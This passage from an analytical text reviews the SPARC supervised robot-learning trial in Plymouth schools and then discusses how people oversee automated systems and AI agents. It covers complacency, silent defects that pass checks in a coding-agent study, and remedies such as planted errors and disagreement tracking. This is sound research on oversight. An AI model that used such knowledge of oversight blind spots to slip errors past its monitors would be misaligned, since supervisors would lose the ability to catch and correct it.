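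"Work" in the prediction should also be read narrowly, to mean only the supervisor's interventions. Suppose the robot makes eight proposals a minute and the supervisor disagrees with half of them at first and with one in eight later on. Her interventions fall from four a minute to one, but she still has to check all eight proposals against what the child is doing, because she cannot know beforehand which one will be wrong. Senft and colleagues had already written in 2015 that they expected SPARC to reduce the therapist's physical interventions, but not the attention she has to pay.

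## 2018–2019: teaching a robot to tutor children in two schools

In October 2019, Senft and colleagues published the trial from the Plymouth schools, where children played the food game. It was the first in which a robot learned through SPARC to interact with people.

The researchers wanted to know only whether the robot could reproduce one person's way of tutoring, and did not try to find the best way. They predicted that the robot, left alone, would use the same actions as its supervisor, as often and at the same moments, and would help the children as much as she did. They also predicted that her workload would fall, but the numbers of proposals she accepted and rejected stayed roughly constant.

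### The children, the game and the three robots

The 75 children whose results Senft and colleagues analysed came from five classes in two primary schools to which the English schools inspectorate had given the same rating. They were 8 to 10 years old, with an average age of 9.4, and 37 were girls. Each child met a NAO robot in one of three conditions, with 25 children in each:

- The *passive* robot read out the instructions, turned its face to follow the child's and swayed slightly. It gave no help during the game.
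- The *supervised* robot learned from the supervisor through SPARC while it tutored. Its policy changed from one child to the next, but the researchers treat these children as one group because the supervisor controlled what the robot did with all of them.
- The *autonomous* robot used the policy that the supervised robot had reached by the end of its training. In place of the supervisor's tablet, a small program accepted every proposal after a short delay.

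A session began with a test on the food web, followed by a short tutorial. The child then played two rounds of the game, took a second test, played two more rounds and took a final test. The game had ten animals, and a round ended when three had run out of energy. An animal that never ate lasted 2.25 minutes, so a round could last longer only if the child had fed most of the animals at least once.

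The robot's 655 actions fell into seven types. It could slide an animal close to a food as a hint, move it all the way there, or move it away from an unsuitable food. It could also point at an item and ask the child to look at it, remind the child of the rules, encourage, or congratulate. Most of the 655 actions paired one of these types with particular items on the screen.

A psychology PhD student at the University of Plymouth supervised all 25 training sessions. She knew the protocol, but nobody had told her the hypotheses or how the robot learned, and nobody commented on her teaching. After she had practised in two sessions, the researchers reset the algorithm so that training started from scratch. She later became an author of the article, though Senft and colleagues state that authorship had not come up at the time and that she took no part in designing the study. She knew little about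 machine learning, which makes her a fair stand-in for a user without technical training. But she was not a primary school teacher, so the trial did not test whether the robot could learn a teacher's professional skills.

The supervisor also led every child through a scripted introduction, then moved out of sight. For ethical reasons, she and another experimenter stayed in the room in all three conditions, so she knew which robot each child had. However, the computer recorded the scores, so her expectations were unlikely to affect them.

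Children were picked at random for each session, but the autonomous sessions could start only after the supervised ones, which trained the robot, had ended. The passive sessions ran alongside both. Children who met the autonomous robot therefore had more time to hear about the game from classmates than those who met the supervised one, and random selection does not remove that difference. Children with special educational needs also played with the robot so that they would not miss out, but the researchers excluded them from the data. The results therefore do not cover autistic children, although the group first proposed SPARC for use in their therapy.

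### How the robot learned

The robot used a form of nearest-neighbour matching, in which a program compares the present situation with stored examples and copies what the supervisor did in the most similar one. The obvious way to measure similarity is to add up the squared differences between two states over all 210 values:

$$d^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{210} (s_i - x_i)^2$$

where $s$ is the present state and $x$ a stored one. This works badly when most of the values have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the supervisor hints at the wheat because the mouse is hungry and far from it, so that two values matter and the other 208 vary at random between 0 and 1. Two random values differ by an average of 1/6 when squared, so the irrelevant ones add about 35 to the sum. The two relevant ones can add at most 2. The program would judge situations alike or unlike almost entirely by things the supervisor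 had not considered.

To deal with this, Senft and colleagues had the supervisor mark on the tablet what her choice was about. The program then stored only the parts of the state connected with what she had marked and ignored the rest when it looked for matches. Each stored example consisted of an action $a$, the shortened state $s'$, and a reward $r$ that recorded whether the action had been right or wrong.

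1. Twice a second it read the current state.
2. It compared that state with every stored example, looking only at the values the example contained.
3. For each action it kept the closest example and worked out an expected reward from it.
4. It took the action with the best expected reward and proposed it to the supervisor if that reward was above a threshold.
5. If she accepted the proposal, the robot carried it out and the program stored a new example with a reward of 1. If she refused it, the robot did nothing and the program stored an example with a reward of −1. In both cases it also adjusted the threshold.

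The supervisor could also choose an action herself at any time, and the program stored it as a good example. At first, the program had no examples, so the robot acted only on her command.

Some stored example is always the nearest, however poor the match, so without the threshold the robot could propose something at every reading, or 240 times in a two-minute round. The threshold lets the robot propose nothing when no stored example is close enough to the present situation.

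A small example with invented numbers shows the steps at work. Let *recency* be a value that jumps to 1 when the child feeds an animal and then fades, and suppose that the program has stored three examples:

| Action | Values kept | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slide the mouse towards the wheat | Mouse's energy 0.2, distance to wheat 0.8 | 1 |
| Congratulate | Recency 0.7 | 1 |
| Congratulate | Recency 0.2 | −1 |

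Now the mouse's energy is 0.3, its distance to the wheat is 0.7 and the recency is 0.3. A simple measure of similarity is 1 minus the root of the average squared difference, and multiplying it by the stored reward gives the expected reward. The mouse's energy and distance each differ from the stored values by 0.1, so the hint has a similarity of 0.9 and an expected reward of 0.9. For congratulating, the closest example is the refused one, whose recency of 0.2 also gives a similarity of 0.9, so the expected reward is −0.9. If the threshold is 0.85, the robot proposes to slide the mouse towards the wheat, but at 0.95 it would say and do nothing.

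If the supervisor refuses, the program stores the hint again, this time with energy 0.3, distance 0.7 and reward −1. Half a second later, that example is the closest match, so the robot leaves the mouse alone until the mouse gets hungrier or moves further away. Unlike Sophie in the simulated kitchen, the school robot could store a prohibition and apply it in similar situations later. But the prohibition depends only on the stored values, which don't include the supervisor's reason. If she refused because the child was already reaching for the mouse, the robot will hold back in some situations where she would have welcomed the hint.

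The robot also learned less when the supervisor replaced a proposal than when she refused it. After a replacement, the program stored the action she had chosen and discarded the proposal without recording that it had been wrong. This happened in the opening log, when she replaced the ill-timed congratulation with a hint about the dragonfly.

The algorithm has no clock, but it can learn when to act because some of the state values fade exponentially after an event. Suppose recency falls as $e^{-t/5}$, where $t$ is the number of seconds since the child last fed an animal. In the example, the supervisor approved praise at a recency of 0.7, about 1.8 seconds after a feeding, and refused it at 0.2, about 8 seconds after. A recency of 0.3 means that about 6 seconds have passed, which is closer to the refused case, so the robot gives no praise.

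This way of learning generalises across similar situations but not across actions. A robot that has learned to slide the mouse towards the wheat cannot propose sliding the grasshopper towards the wheat as a hint until somebody has demonstrated it, because the two are separate actions among the 655.

### How closely the robot copied its supervisor

Comparing two policies over 210 values and 655 actions is impractical, so Senft and colleagues used two simpler measures. They counted how often each type of action occurred with each child and measured the time between each action and when the child had last fed an animal.

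They report the comparisons as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data if there is a real difference, divided by their probability if there is none:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{difference})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no difference})}$$

The researchers take a value above 3 as evidence for a difference and a value below 1/3 as evidence against one. Anything in between is inconclusive. (Their article describes the Bayes factor as how much of the variance a factor explains, but that is a different quantity, and as a share it could never exceed 1.) These are the values for the supervised robot against the autonomous one:

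| Type of action | Bayes factor for frequency | Bayes factor for timing |
|---|---|---|
| Congratulate | 37.8 | 0.20 |
| Encourage | 51,000 | 0.21 |
| Remind of the rules | 1,600 | 0.13 |
| Draw attention to an item | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Slide an animal close to food | 21.7 | 0.15 |

On average, the autonomous robot acted at the same moments as the supervised one, but it performed four of the five types of action at different rates. It also seems to have acted more often. The degrees of freedom in the timing analysis imply 1,216 actions by the supervised robot and 1,390 by the autonomous one. The autonomous robot's rounds were also slightly shorter, so this comes to about 7.5 actions a minute, compared with about 6.3 for the supervised robot.

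Senft and colleagues suspect that the algorithm caused the differences in frequency, because nearest-neighbour matching uses some stored examples far more often than others. An example with one marked value is matched more easily than an example with five, because all five rarely line up at once. If the supervisor tended to mark fewer values when she encouraged a child than when she gave a hint, the robot would encourage children more often than she had. It is unknown whether she did, but a robot could in this way copy each decision faithfully and still get the overall mix of actions wrong.

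A child would notice if a tutor said "keep going" at sensible moments but twice as often as before, and might find the tutor tiresome. The article gives no range within which a change in frequency would be harmless.

The timing result is the better evidence that the robot learned something about social behaviour. Each type of action had its own typical delay after a feeding, except encouragement and reminders of the rules, which the supervisor seemed to use at similar moments. The autonomous robot reproduced these delays although nobody had programmed them. But the comparison covers only average delays after one kind of event. Congratulations two seconds after a feeding count as well timed even if the child has just made three mistakes in a row, and a robot could match the average by being sometimes too early and sometimes too late. The researchers call the two measures a proxy that misses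 the complex ways actions depend on the situation.

The researchers predicted that the autonomous robot would use only actions the supervisor had demonstrated, and they report that it did. For example, she never had the robot move an animal all the way to its food, and the autonomous robot never did so either. This prediction was almost certain to hold because the program could only select from stored examples. The result confirms that the software worked as designed, which matters for safety, but it is not evidence that the robot had understood which actions suit a child.

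### What the children did in the game

The researchers counted how many of the 25 correct pairings of animal and food a child made in each round, counting repeats once. They also measured how long each round lasted, since a child who played well kept the animals alive longer. The table gives the averages.

| Measure and robot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different correct feedings, passive | 7.7 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
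| Different correct feedings, supervised | 10.1 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| Different correct feedings, autonomous | 10.2 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Length in minutes, passive | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| Length in minutes, supervised | 1.91 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Length in minutes, autonomous | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.81 |

Children with either active robot found more correct feedings than those with the passive one, and the two active robots did equally well (Bayes factor 0.15). This is the trial's most favourable result for SPARC, because the autonomous robot matched the supervised one without anyone choosing its actions.

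The advantage was largest in the first round, when children with the supervised robot found 31% more feedings than those with the passive one. By the last round, the difference had fallen to 14%. Children with the passive robot narrowed the gap through practice, and most of their improvement came between the second and third rounds, when they took the second knowledge test. That test asked them to connect animals with their food, which may have made them think about links that the active robots had already been pointing out, although the study did not examine this.

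Senft and colleagues report Bayes factors of 512 for the supervised robot against the passive one and 246 for the autonomous robot against the passive one, but their overall test of the three groups gives only 5.76. That test and the group averages imply a $t$ value of about 2.8 for supervised against passive, which corresponds to a Bayes factor below 10 with 25 children in each group. Values in the hundreds would arise if the pairwise tests had counted each child's four rounds as four independent observations. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is moderate. The code, pre-processed data and analysis scripts are public, so anyone can check the calculation.

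The same caution applies more strongly to the length of the rounds. The overall test was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.04, although the pairwise comparison between the supervised and passive robots gave 118. The comparison between the autonomous and passive robots gave 2.90, just short of the researchers' cut-off. Rounds with the autonomous robot were on average a little shorter than those with the supervised robot, but the Bayes factor of 0.29 favours no difference. Practice did not lengthen the rounds in any group, partly because many children never got past the limit of 2.25 minutes.

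The two measures also affect each other, since feeding animals keeps a round going and a longer round leaves more time for feeding. The average number of different feedings divided by the average length of a round is 5.4 a minute with the passive robot, 5.6 with the supervised one and 5.8 with the autonomous one. Children with an active robot therefore found correct feedings only slightly faster, but their rounds lasted about 15 seconds longer. The robot may have lengthened the rounds, for instance by pointing at an animal that was about to starve, but the averages cannot show whether extra feedings led to longer rounds or longer rounds led to extra feedings.

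A child could also raise the count without working anything out. When the robot slid the mouse towards the wheat, it gave away a correct answer, and a child who then dragged the mouse the rest of the way added one to the count. In the opening log, the child fed the mouse this way a few seconds after the robot's hint. Senft and colleagues present such moments as discoveries that the robot helped along. The knowledge tests could show whether the children remembered the answers.

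### What the children learned

In each test, the child drew lines on the screen between animals and what they eat. Of the 120 possible links, 25 were correct. The score corrected for guessing:

$$P = \frac{g - (g+b)\cdot\frac{25}{120}}{25 - 25\cdot\frac{25}{120}}$$

where $g$ is the number of good links a child drew and $b$ the number of bad ones. A child who drew links at random would score about 0, and one who drew the 25 correct links and no others would score 1. Five good links and three bad ones give 0.168.

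The *learning gain* is the share of the missing knowledge that a child acquired between the first test and the last:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{P_{\text{final}} - P_{\text{initial}}}{1 - P_{\text{initial}}}$$

It averaged 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one. The Bayes factor for a difference between the three was 0.15, so the results are between six and seven times as probable if the robot's behaviour made no difference as if it did.

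All three groups learned something. A child who began with a score of 0.168 and had a gain of 0.12 would finish at about 0.27, or two or three more correct links. That is reasonable for seven or eight minutes of play, but the children learned this much from the game and the tests whether or not the robot helped them. Having a supervisor at a tablet make several decisions a minute for each child did not measurably increase their learning.

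The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the autonomous robot. The 95% confidence intervals for learning gain were 0.07 to 0.18 with the passive robot and 0.09 to 0.19 with the autonomous one. Together, they are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage for the autonomous robot to an advantage of about 0.09, which would be three quarters of the passive group's average gain.

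It is unclear why more correct feedings did not lead to more learning. The count restarted every round, so a child could feed the same eleven pairs four times and score well without meeting the other fourteen. A child who followed a hint also did not have to remember why it was right. Senft and colleagues say that learning outcomes were not critical to the study, because they wanted the robot to copy the supervisor, whatever the supervisor's effect. By that standard, the autonomous robot succeeded by matching a supervisor who made no difference to the test results, but a school deciding whether to buy such a robot would want it to help children learn.

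### The missing comparisons

The study compared the supervisor's way of tutoring only with a passive robot. This comparison shows that some robot activity helps in the game, but not that the benefit came from what the robot was taught. Senft and colleagues concede that a hand-designed policy, or even a random one, might have done at least as well.

Even a robot that acted at random might be of some use as a tutor. If it moved animals towards items by choosing at random from the 120 possible links, about one hint in five would be correct. Some of its encouragement would come at good moments by chance. It would also draw attention to the screen and keep the child company, which might by itself make a round last longer. The 2015 experiment had included a robot that proposed actions at random, though under a supervisor who could overrule it. It would be unethical to let a robot choose at random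 from all 655 actions in a school, but the researchers could have restricted it to harmless ones.

Comparing the supervisor-trained robot with one that followed a hand-written policy would have been a stricter test. The game's software already had to track what each animal ate and how much energy it had left, so an engineer could have written two rules telling the robot to slide an animal towards something it can eat when its energy drops below a third, and to congratulate the child two seconds after a correct feeding. If that robot had done as well as the one the supervisor trained, SPARC would still let people who cannot program decide how the robot behaves, which was one of the group's reasons for designing it, but it would not have produced a better tutor.

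Much of the engineering happened before the supervisor arrived. Someone had already chosen the 210 values the robot could learn from, including energy and distance, and written its sentences and movements. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that the design phase needs technical expertise and claim only that nobody needs it afterwards. The trial supports this claim for one game but doesn't show how much work a new game would take.

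The children's results don't show whether SPARC produces a better policy than learning from recordings would. The autonomous robot used examples gathered in 25 sessions. A Wizard of Oz operator could have produced similar examples, except for the refused proposals, and a program could have learned from them afterwards. SPARC differs in letting the supervisor see and respond to the robot's proposals while she teaches. To test whether this improves the policy, the researchers would have needed a second autonomous robot trained only on the actions the supervisor chose herself.

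The study also relied on a single supervisor. Twenty-five children met the autonomous robot, which is enough for a rough estimate of how that robot affects children of this age. But one person had taught the robot its policy in one course of training, so the study provides only one example of what SPARC produces. Another supervisor might mark different features on the tablet, prefer hints to praise, or let more bad proposals through, and the result might be much better or much worse. Senft and colleagues say they would like to see the experiment repeated with other people. In the 2017 experiment, where 40 people taught the same virtual robot, about a third of the attempts with SPARC failed, so the differences between supervisors are unlikely to be trivial.

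### Whether the robot was sociable

According to Senft and colleagues, the robot "successfully learned social and pedagogical behavior". Of the measures they report, only the timing of the robot's remarks concerns social behavior, and they measured it only relative to an event in the game. The other measures cover how often the robot acted, how the children played and what they knew at the end. The researchers did not report whether children liked the autonomous robot, found it pushy or felt it was paying attention to them. No independent observer judged whether its remarks suited the moment.

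The game measures cannot fill this gap. A robot that talks over a child or praises her in a patronising way may still get her to feed more animals if its hints are correct, while a tactful robot may not improve her score. The two active robots had equal effects on play, but the children could have found them equally pleasant or merely tolerated one of them for eight minutes. One child dropped out with the passive robot, two with the supervised one and none with the autonomous one, which is far too few to judge how welcome each robot was.

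Better evidence would not have been hard to collect. The parents had agreed to video recording, so teachers who did not know which robot was which could have watched short clips and rated each remark as welcome, neutral or out of place. Asking the children a few questions after the last test would also have helped, although children of that age may well be polite about a robot they have just met. Such ratings matter more for the autonomous robot than for the supervised one, because the supervisor usually stopped a misplaced "well done" before the child heard it, whereas the program that replaced her accepted every proposal.

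## The supervisor's workload, attention and mistakes

As the robot learned, the supervisor in the Plymouth schools did not accept more of its proposals, refuse fewer or choose fewer actions herself, although Senft and colleagues had expected all three. In an average session she accepted 17.2 proposals and refused 41.7, an acceptance rate of 29.2%, and chose another 25.8 actions herself. The four rounds of the game lasted about 7.7 minutes in total, so she made around eleven decisions a minute while also watching the child.

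The researchers fitted straight lines to the data from the 25 sessions to look for a trend. The lines explained 2% of the variation in accepted proposals, 9% in refused proposals and 0.1% in actions the supervisor started herself. With only 25 points, a line has to explain about 16% of the variation to pass the usual test of significance, so the test could have missed a slight improvement. It would probably have detected a fall in workload large enough to free the supervisor for other work.

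The robot still did far better than chance, since a random pick from 655 actions would almost never have been the one the supervisor wanted. But she herself chose three in five of the actions it carried out.

The one-minute log of the 23rd child's session suggests how she kept up this pace. Her four refusals took between 1.0 and 1.7 seconds each, and her two confirmations took 0.9 and 2.3 seconds. Replacing a proposal with her own hint took 2.8 seconds the first time and 6.1 the second, because she had to find the action she wanted. Refusing was therefore a quick way to clear a proposal from the screen, whether or not she disagreed with it.

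The log also contains a refusal that she seems to have reversed almost at once. The robot proposed to congratulate the child, and she pressed "wait" a second later. The child then made a fly eat an apple, which was a new success to praise, and a second and a half after pressing "wait" she had the robot congratulate the child. The robot had to learn from both decisions, although they were opposite responses to the same remark.

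### Why she refused good proposals

The supervisor's diary shows that she knew she was refusing too many proposals. In the third session she wrote that she was dismissing more than she wanted to, and "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". In the fourth she found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about the twelfth session she let it carry out more of its proposals, but in the thirteenth she noted that she had been "auto-skipping" good ones. After many sessions she reported that the robot had become really easy to control, but that she still tended to stop its proposals "even when they are valid".

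The acceptance rate therefore depends on her trust in the robot as well as on the quality of its proposals. If, for example, one in four of the proposals she refused was good, accepting those too would have brought the total to 27.6 of the 58.9 proposals in an average session, or 47% instead of 29%. Nobody recorded how many refused proposals were good, so the robot may have improved without this being reflected in the rate.

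The supervisor also refused some proposals for reasons unrelated to errors. In the sixth session, she held back proposals because she wanted to slow the game down by having the robot do less overall. She could therefore refuse even a correct hint proposed at a sensible moment.

According to Senft and colleagues, the main reason for her constant workload was that the robot made proposals too often, which overloaded her and sometimes left her too little time to judge them. Under that pressure, refusing good proposals can be a reasonable policy. Let $p$ be the probability, as she sees it, that a proposal is good. Let $c_b$ be the cost of letting a bad one through and $c_g$ the cost of stopping a good one. She does better to refuse whenever

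$$(1-p)\,c_b > p\,c_g, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad p < \frac{c_b}{c_b + c_g}.$$

If the supervisor thinks an ill-judged remark to a child is four times as bad as a missed opportunity, she should refuse every proposal that she is less than 80% sure is good. She has only a second or two to look at the screen and the child, so she will often be less sure than that. She can also choose a good action herself a moment after refusing it, so a mistaken refusal does even less harm.

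The calculation leaves out how a refusal affects the robot's learning. After a refusal, the robot may withhold a good hint from later children. The supervisor had no reason to consider this effect, since she did not know how the robot learned.

Her diary shows the same problem with the buttons. She used "skip" and "cancel" interchangeably when responding to proposals, although the two taught the robot different things. The program then treated her arbitrary choice of button as meaningful.

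Studies of robot teaching have found misunderstandings of this sort. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, examined 20 studies and found that people judge what a robot has learned by how it behaves, since they can't see its stored data. In some of the studies, the robot learned nothing during the interaction, but its gaze and responsiveness convinced people that it did, and they exaggerated their movements or changed their timing to help it. In a 2024 experiment, people gave redundant demonstrations when the robot did not show them what it had learned, and feedback from the robot reduced their mental workload. Dallas and colleagues did not conduct a systematic review, so their examples don't show how common the problem is.

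SPARC should do well by this standard, because the supervisor sees some of what the robot has learned in every proposal. But she can't tell from a proposal why the robot made it. If the robot congratulates too early because of a refusal she gave for some other reason three sessions ago, she sees only another bad proposal and trusts the robot a little less.

The learning algorithm may also have contributed. The supervisor's decisions could add up to 85 stored examples in a session, or about 2,100 over the whole training. As examples accumulated, a larger share of situations would have had a match close enough to trigger a proposal, so the robot would have proposed more as it learned unless the threshold for making proposals rose just as quickly. The researchers did not test this, but it would explain why the robot kept making proposals.

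### The work felt lighter

She nevertheless reported that her workload had fallen. As evidence, Senft and colleagues mention that she eventually typed her observations on a laptop at the start of an interaction while keeping an eye on the tablet.

Since she made as many decisions as before, each one must have become easier. Practice is the simplest explanation. In the 2017 baking experiment, people also taught faster from one session to the next, although the robot started each session untrained. The supervisor in Plymouth would have learned where the buttons were, how children played the game and which proposals she could dismiss at a glance.

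The trial measured workload only by counting her inputs, so it's hard to tell whether she was paying less attention or had become better at the job. Giving her the workload questionnaire from the 2017 experiment after each school session might have shown which. The difference matters for a school, because a skilled supervisor who is still fully occupied cannot teach the rest of the class.

### Whether the robot behaved well throughout

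Senft and colleagues conclude that SPARC allows efficient teaching while "maintaining an appropriate robot behaviour throughout". They argue that the supervisor vetted each action before the robot carried it out. But she wrote in her diary that she sometimes missed the button and let through actions she had meant to stop.

The article does not report how often this happened. The researchers recorded only whether the robot executed each proposal or the supervisor refused it, so an action she let through by mistake would look like one she had approved. Some of the 17.2 accepted proposals may have been such mistakes.

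The conclusion is probably still true in the weak sense that the robot did nothing unsafe, because the 655 actions on its list included nothing worse than an unnecessary hint or a badly timed remark. The engineers who wrote the list made the robot safe, so the children would have been protected even if the supervisor had left the room, as the later sessions with the autonomous robot confirm. The conclusion is false for at least a few moments in the stronger sense that the robot did only what its supervisor thought right.

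A mistake the supervisor misses also counts as passive approval, so the robot is more likely to repeat it, and a supervisor whose attention is fading may miss it again.

The number of unwanted actions that reach a child in a session is

$$U = b \times m,$$

where $b$ is the number of bad proposals and $m$ the share of them that the supervisor misses. Learning is supposed to reduce $b$, but it may also raise $m$, because a person who seldom finds an error has less reason to look for one. The following table is an illustration. It treats all 41.7 refused proposals as bad, and the other inputs are invented.

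| | Early robot | Improved robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals per session | 41.7 | 5 |
| Share that the supervisor misses | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| Bad proposals that she stops | 40.9 | 4.0 |
| Unwanted actions that reach the child | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The improved robot makes about an eighth as many bad proposals, but slightly more bad proposals reach the child than before. If the supervisor missed fewer than one in six of them, the child would be better off. Either way, the number of proposals she has to stop falls by 90%, which would be a great success by the SPARC studies' measure of workload.

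The Plymouth trial could not test whether real supervisors lose attention this quickly, because the robot's errors never became rare.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The worry is much older than social robots. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants automate the routine work and leave a person to watch and take over when something goes wrong. That person gets little practice at the work she may have to take over, and she has to do it when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

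A robot's supervisor could also lose practice. The supervisor in Plymouth had plenty, because she chose 25.8 actions a session herself. But if SPARC worked as its designers hoped, a therapist might spend months approving proposals and seldom decide for herself how to respond to a child. Her idea of a good response might also drift towards what the robot usually proposes, and she would then stop noticing some of its faults.

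The supervisor in Plymouth had too much to check, rather than trouble staying vigilant, because the robot made a proposal about every eight seconds. With a much better robot, the danger would be that she no longer saw much point in checking.

Psychologists use the term *complacency* for insufficient monitoring of automation that usually works. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines for them. People caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task. The supervisor's typing notes on her laptop while the robot worked may show that she had capacity to spare, but divided attention is also the condition under which complacency appears. She does not seem to have been complacent,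 since she kept refusing about seven proposals in ten.

The best-known accident of this kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake, but she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency as a contributing factor.

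A badly timed compliment from a robot tutor can't do harm comparable to the test car's. The car's driver also had no prompt to approve each manoeuvre, so she had to notice the danger herself. A SPARC robot shows each action on a screen before performing it, which reminds the supervisor to look. But the reminder is the same for good and bad proposals, and after a hundred good ones the supervisor may respond to it out of habit.

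### Recent experiments with AI agents

Most of the recent evidence on human oversight comes from software agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Their developers rely heavily on people to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

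Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with the agent and recorded where they looked, what they clicked and how their bodies responded. For each participant, the agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made the checks fail visibly, and sometimes introduced a "silent" defect that passed them.

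People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling very confident in their judgement. Some had run only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence in front of them but misread it. The measurements matter because a participant could look busy and sincerely feel attentive without examining the faulty part of the code.

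Errors of tact are usually silent in this sense. No test fails when a robot praises a child at the wrong moment, and a polite child may carry on as if nothing had happened. A frown or a sigh would reveal the error, but only after the remark. To prevent the remark, the supervisor has to recognise the error without any warning on her screen. She also has far less time than a programmer, who can reread code or run another test.

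Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, whose accounts resemble the predicted path from careful supervision to complacency. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it was "doing a good job". Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Several sensibly chose to check less when little was at stake, but others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. The interviews are too few to show how common either pattern is, and they leave out any lapses the participants never noticed.

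It is somewhat uncertain whether these results apply to people who supervise robots. A coding agent delivers finished work, whereas a SPARC supervisor decides on one small action at a time, and "say well done now" is easier to judge than a page of code. The supervisor may also care more about a child she can see than about a program written for an experiment. However, social errors leave fewer traces than programming errors, and she has only seconds to correct the robot.

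### Which remedies help

One remedy is to show people more clearly what the machine is about to do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries, participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

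Greater confidence without greater accuracy may lead those users to check less. The gain in speed could be more useful to a robot's supervisor, because an error she recognises after the correction window has closed counts as missed. Finding the same errors sooner would let her stop more of them. For instance, a tablet could show "congratulate: fed the mouse 2 seconds ago" instead of "congratulate", so that she would not have to work out which success prompted the suggestion. Nobody has shown that this would help during a session with a child.

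Making fewer proposals addresses the complaint in the diary more directly. Senft and colleagues suggest giving the supervisor control over the settings of the learning algorithm, and the threshold for making proposals is an obvious one to include. Cutting good and bad proposals alike would achieve little, though. If the robot had made half as many proposals in each session, with the same proportion of good ones, the supervisor would have had about 21 fewer to refuse and 9 fewer to accept, but she would have had to choose those 9 good actions herself. At the speeds in the one-minute log, she would have saved roughly 40 seconds a session on refusals and confirmations and spent nearly all of it choosing the 9 actions. This estimate is rough because it relies on one minute of data, but it suggests that the robot has to drop its bad proposals in particular.

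The robot would be able to do this if it could reliably estimate when it was likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, about a quarter less. The second system was probably better at picking out the cases that needed a human. The supervisor in Plymouth had to review every proposal because the robot presented them all in the same way.

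Dallas and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the robot teaching studies they reviewed, in which the robot's progress seemed to depend more on when people gave input than on how much they gave. Some of those robots asked for help only at chosen moments and otherwise acted without approval, which would be too risky in a school. It would be safer to keep the veto on every action and use the robot's confidence only to highlight doubtful proposals.

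If the robot highlights its doubtful proposals in red, the supervisor will focus on those and check the rest less closely, so errors the robot makes with high confidence are more likely to be missed. A correction window that shortens as confidence rises would also leave less time to correct these errors. No published trial appears to have compared highlighted proposals with plain ones, or adjustable windows with fixed ones, for a robot that learns social behaviour.

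Other remedies aim at the supervisor's attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. This would work well in SPARC. The program could occasionally propose something plainly wrong, such as congratulating a child who has just let an animal starve, and withdraw it at the last moment if the supervisor did not react. The child would never hear it, and the program would leave it out of the robot's training data. Planted errors would give an estimate of $m$, the missing quantity in the illustration above, and might also keep the supervisor alert by making errors less rare. They would also give her more decisions to make, so they suit a robot that is nearly always right better than the one in Plymouth.

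The same paper suggests tracking how often the user disagrees with the agent, since a decline may mean that her judgement is slipping. SPARC's designers predicted such a decline and would have counted it as success. Refusals fall both when the robot proposes fewer bad actions and when the supervisor overlooks more of them, so their number alone isn't enough to identify the cause. If she still caught nearly all the planted errors while her refusals fell, the decline would be due to the robot's better proposals.

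*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that the person doing the checking should not be someone who benefits from approval. This is difficult under passive approval, which is attractive because it saves the supervisor effort. A tired therapist benefits slightly from letting the next proposal through. A colleague could review a sample of recorded sessions afterwards, with time to replay each remark and watch the child's reaction. The colleague could not undo the mistakes, but could tell the supervisor which kinds the supervisor had been missing and remove them from the robot's stored examples.

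## From 2019: autism therapy, exercise coaching and design with experts

SPARC came out of DREAM, the European project that funded the 2015 experiment with the child-robot. Between 2014 and 2019, DREAM's psychologists and engineers also built a supervised robot for treating autistic children and began testing it in Romania. The project's two randomised trials were published in December 2025. A group in Bristol, which included Séverin Lemaignan from the Plymouth trial, used SPARC to have a fitness instructor teach a robot coach in a gym. The therapy trials measured what the children gained, but their robot seems to have followed a script. The gym robot did learn from its supervisor, though there is little published evidence of how well it behaved.

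### How DREAM divided the work

An operator gives the robot goals and the robot works towards them on its own, according to *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016), an early DREAM paper. The goals came from exercises in imitation, turn-taking and joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as another person. Therapists wrote a script for each exercise that set out the robot's behaviour step by step. An imitation exercise ran roughly as follows:

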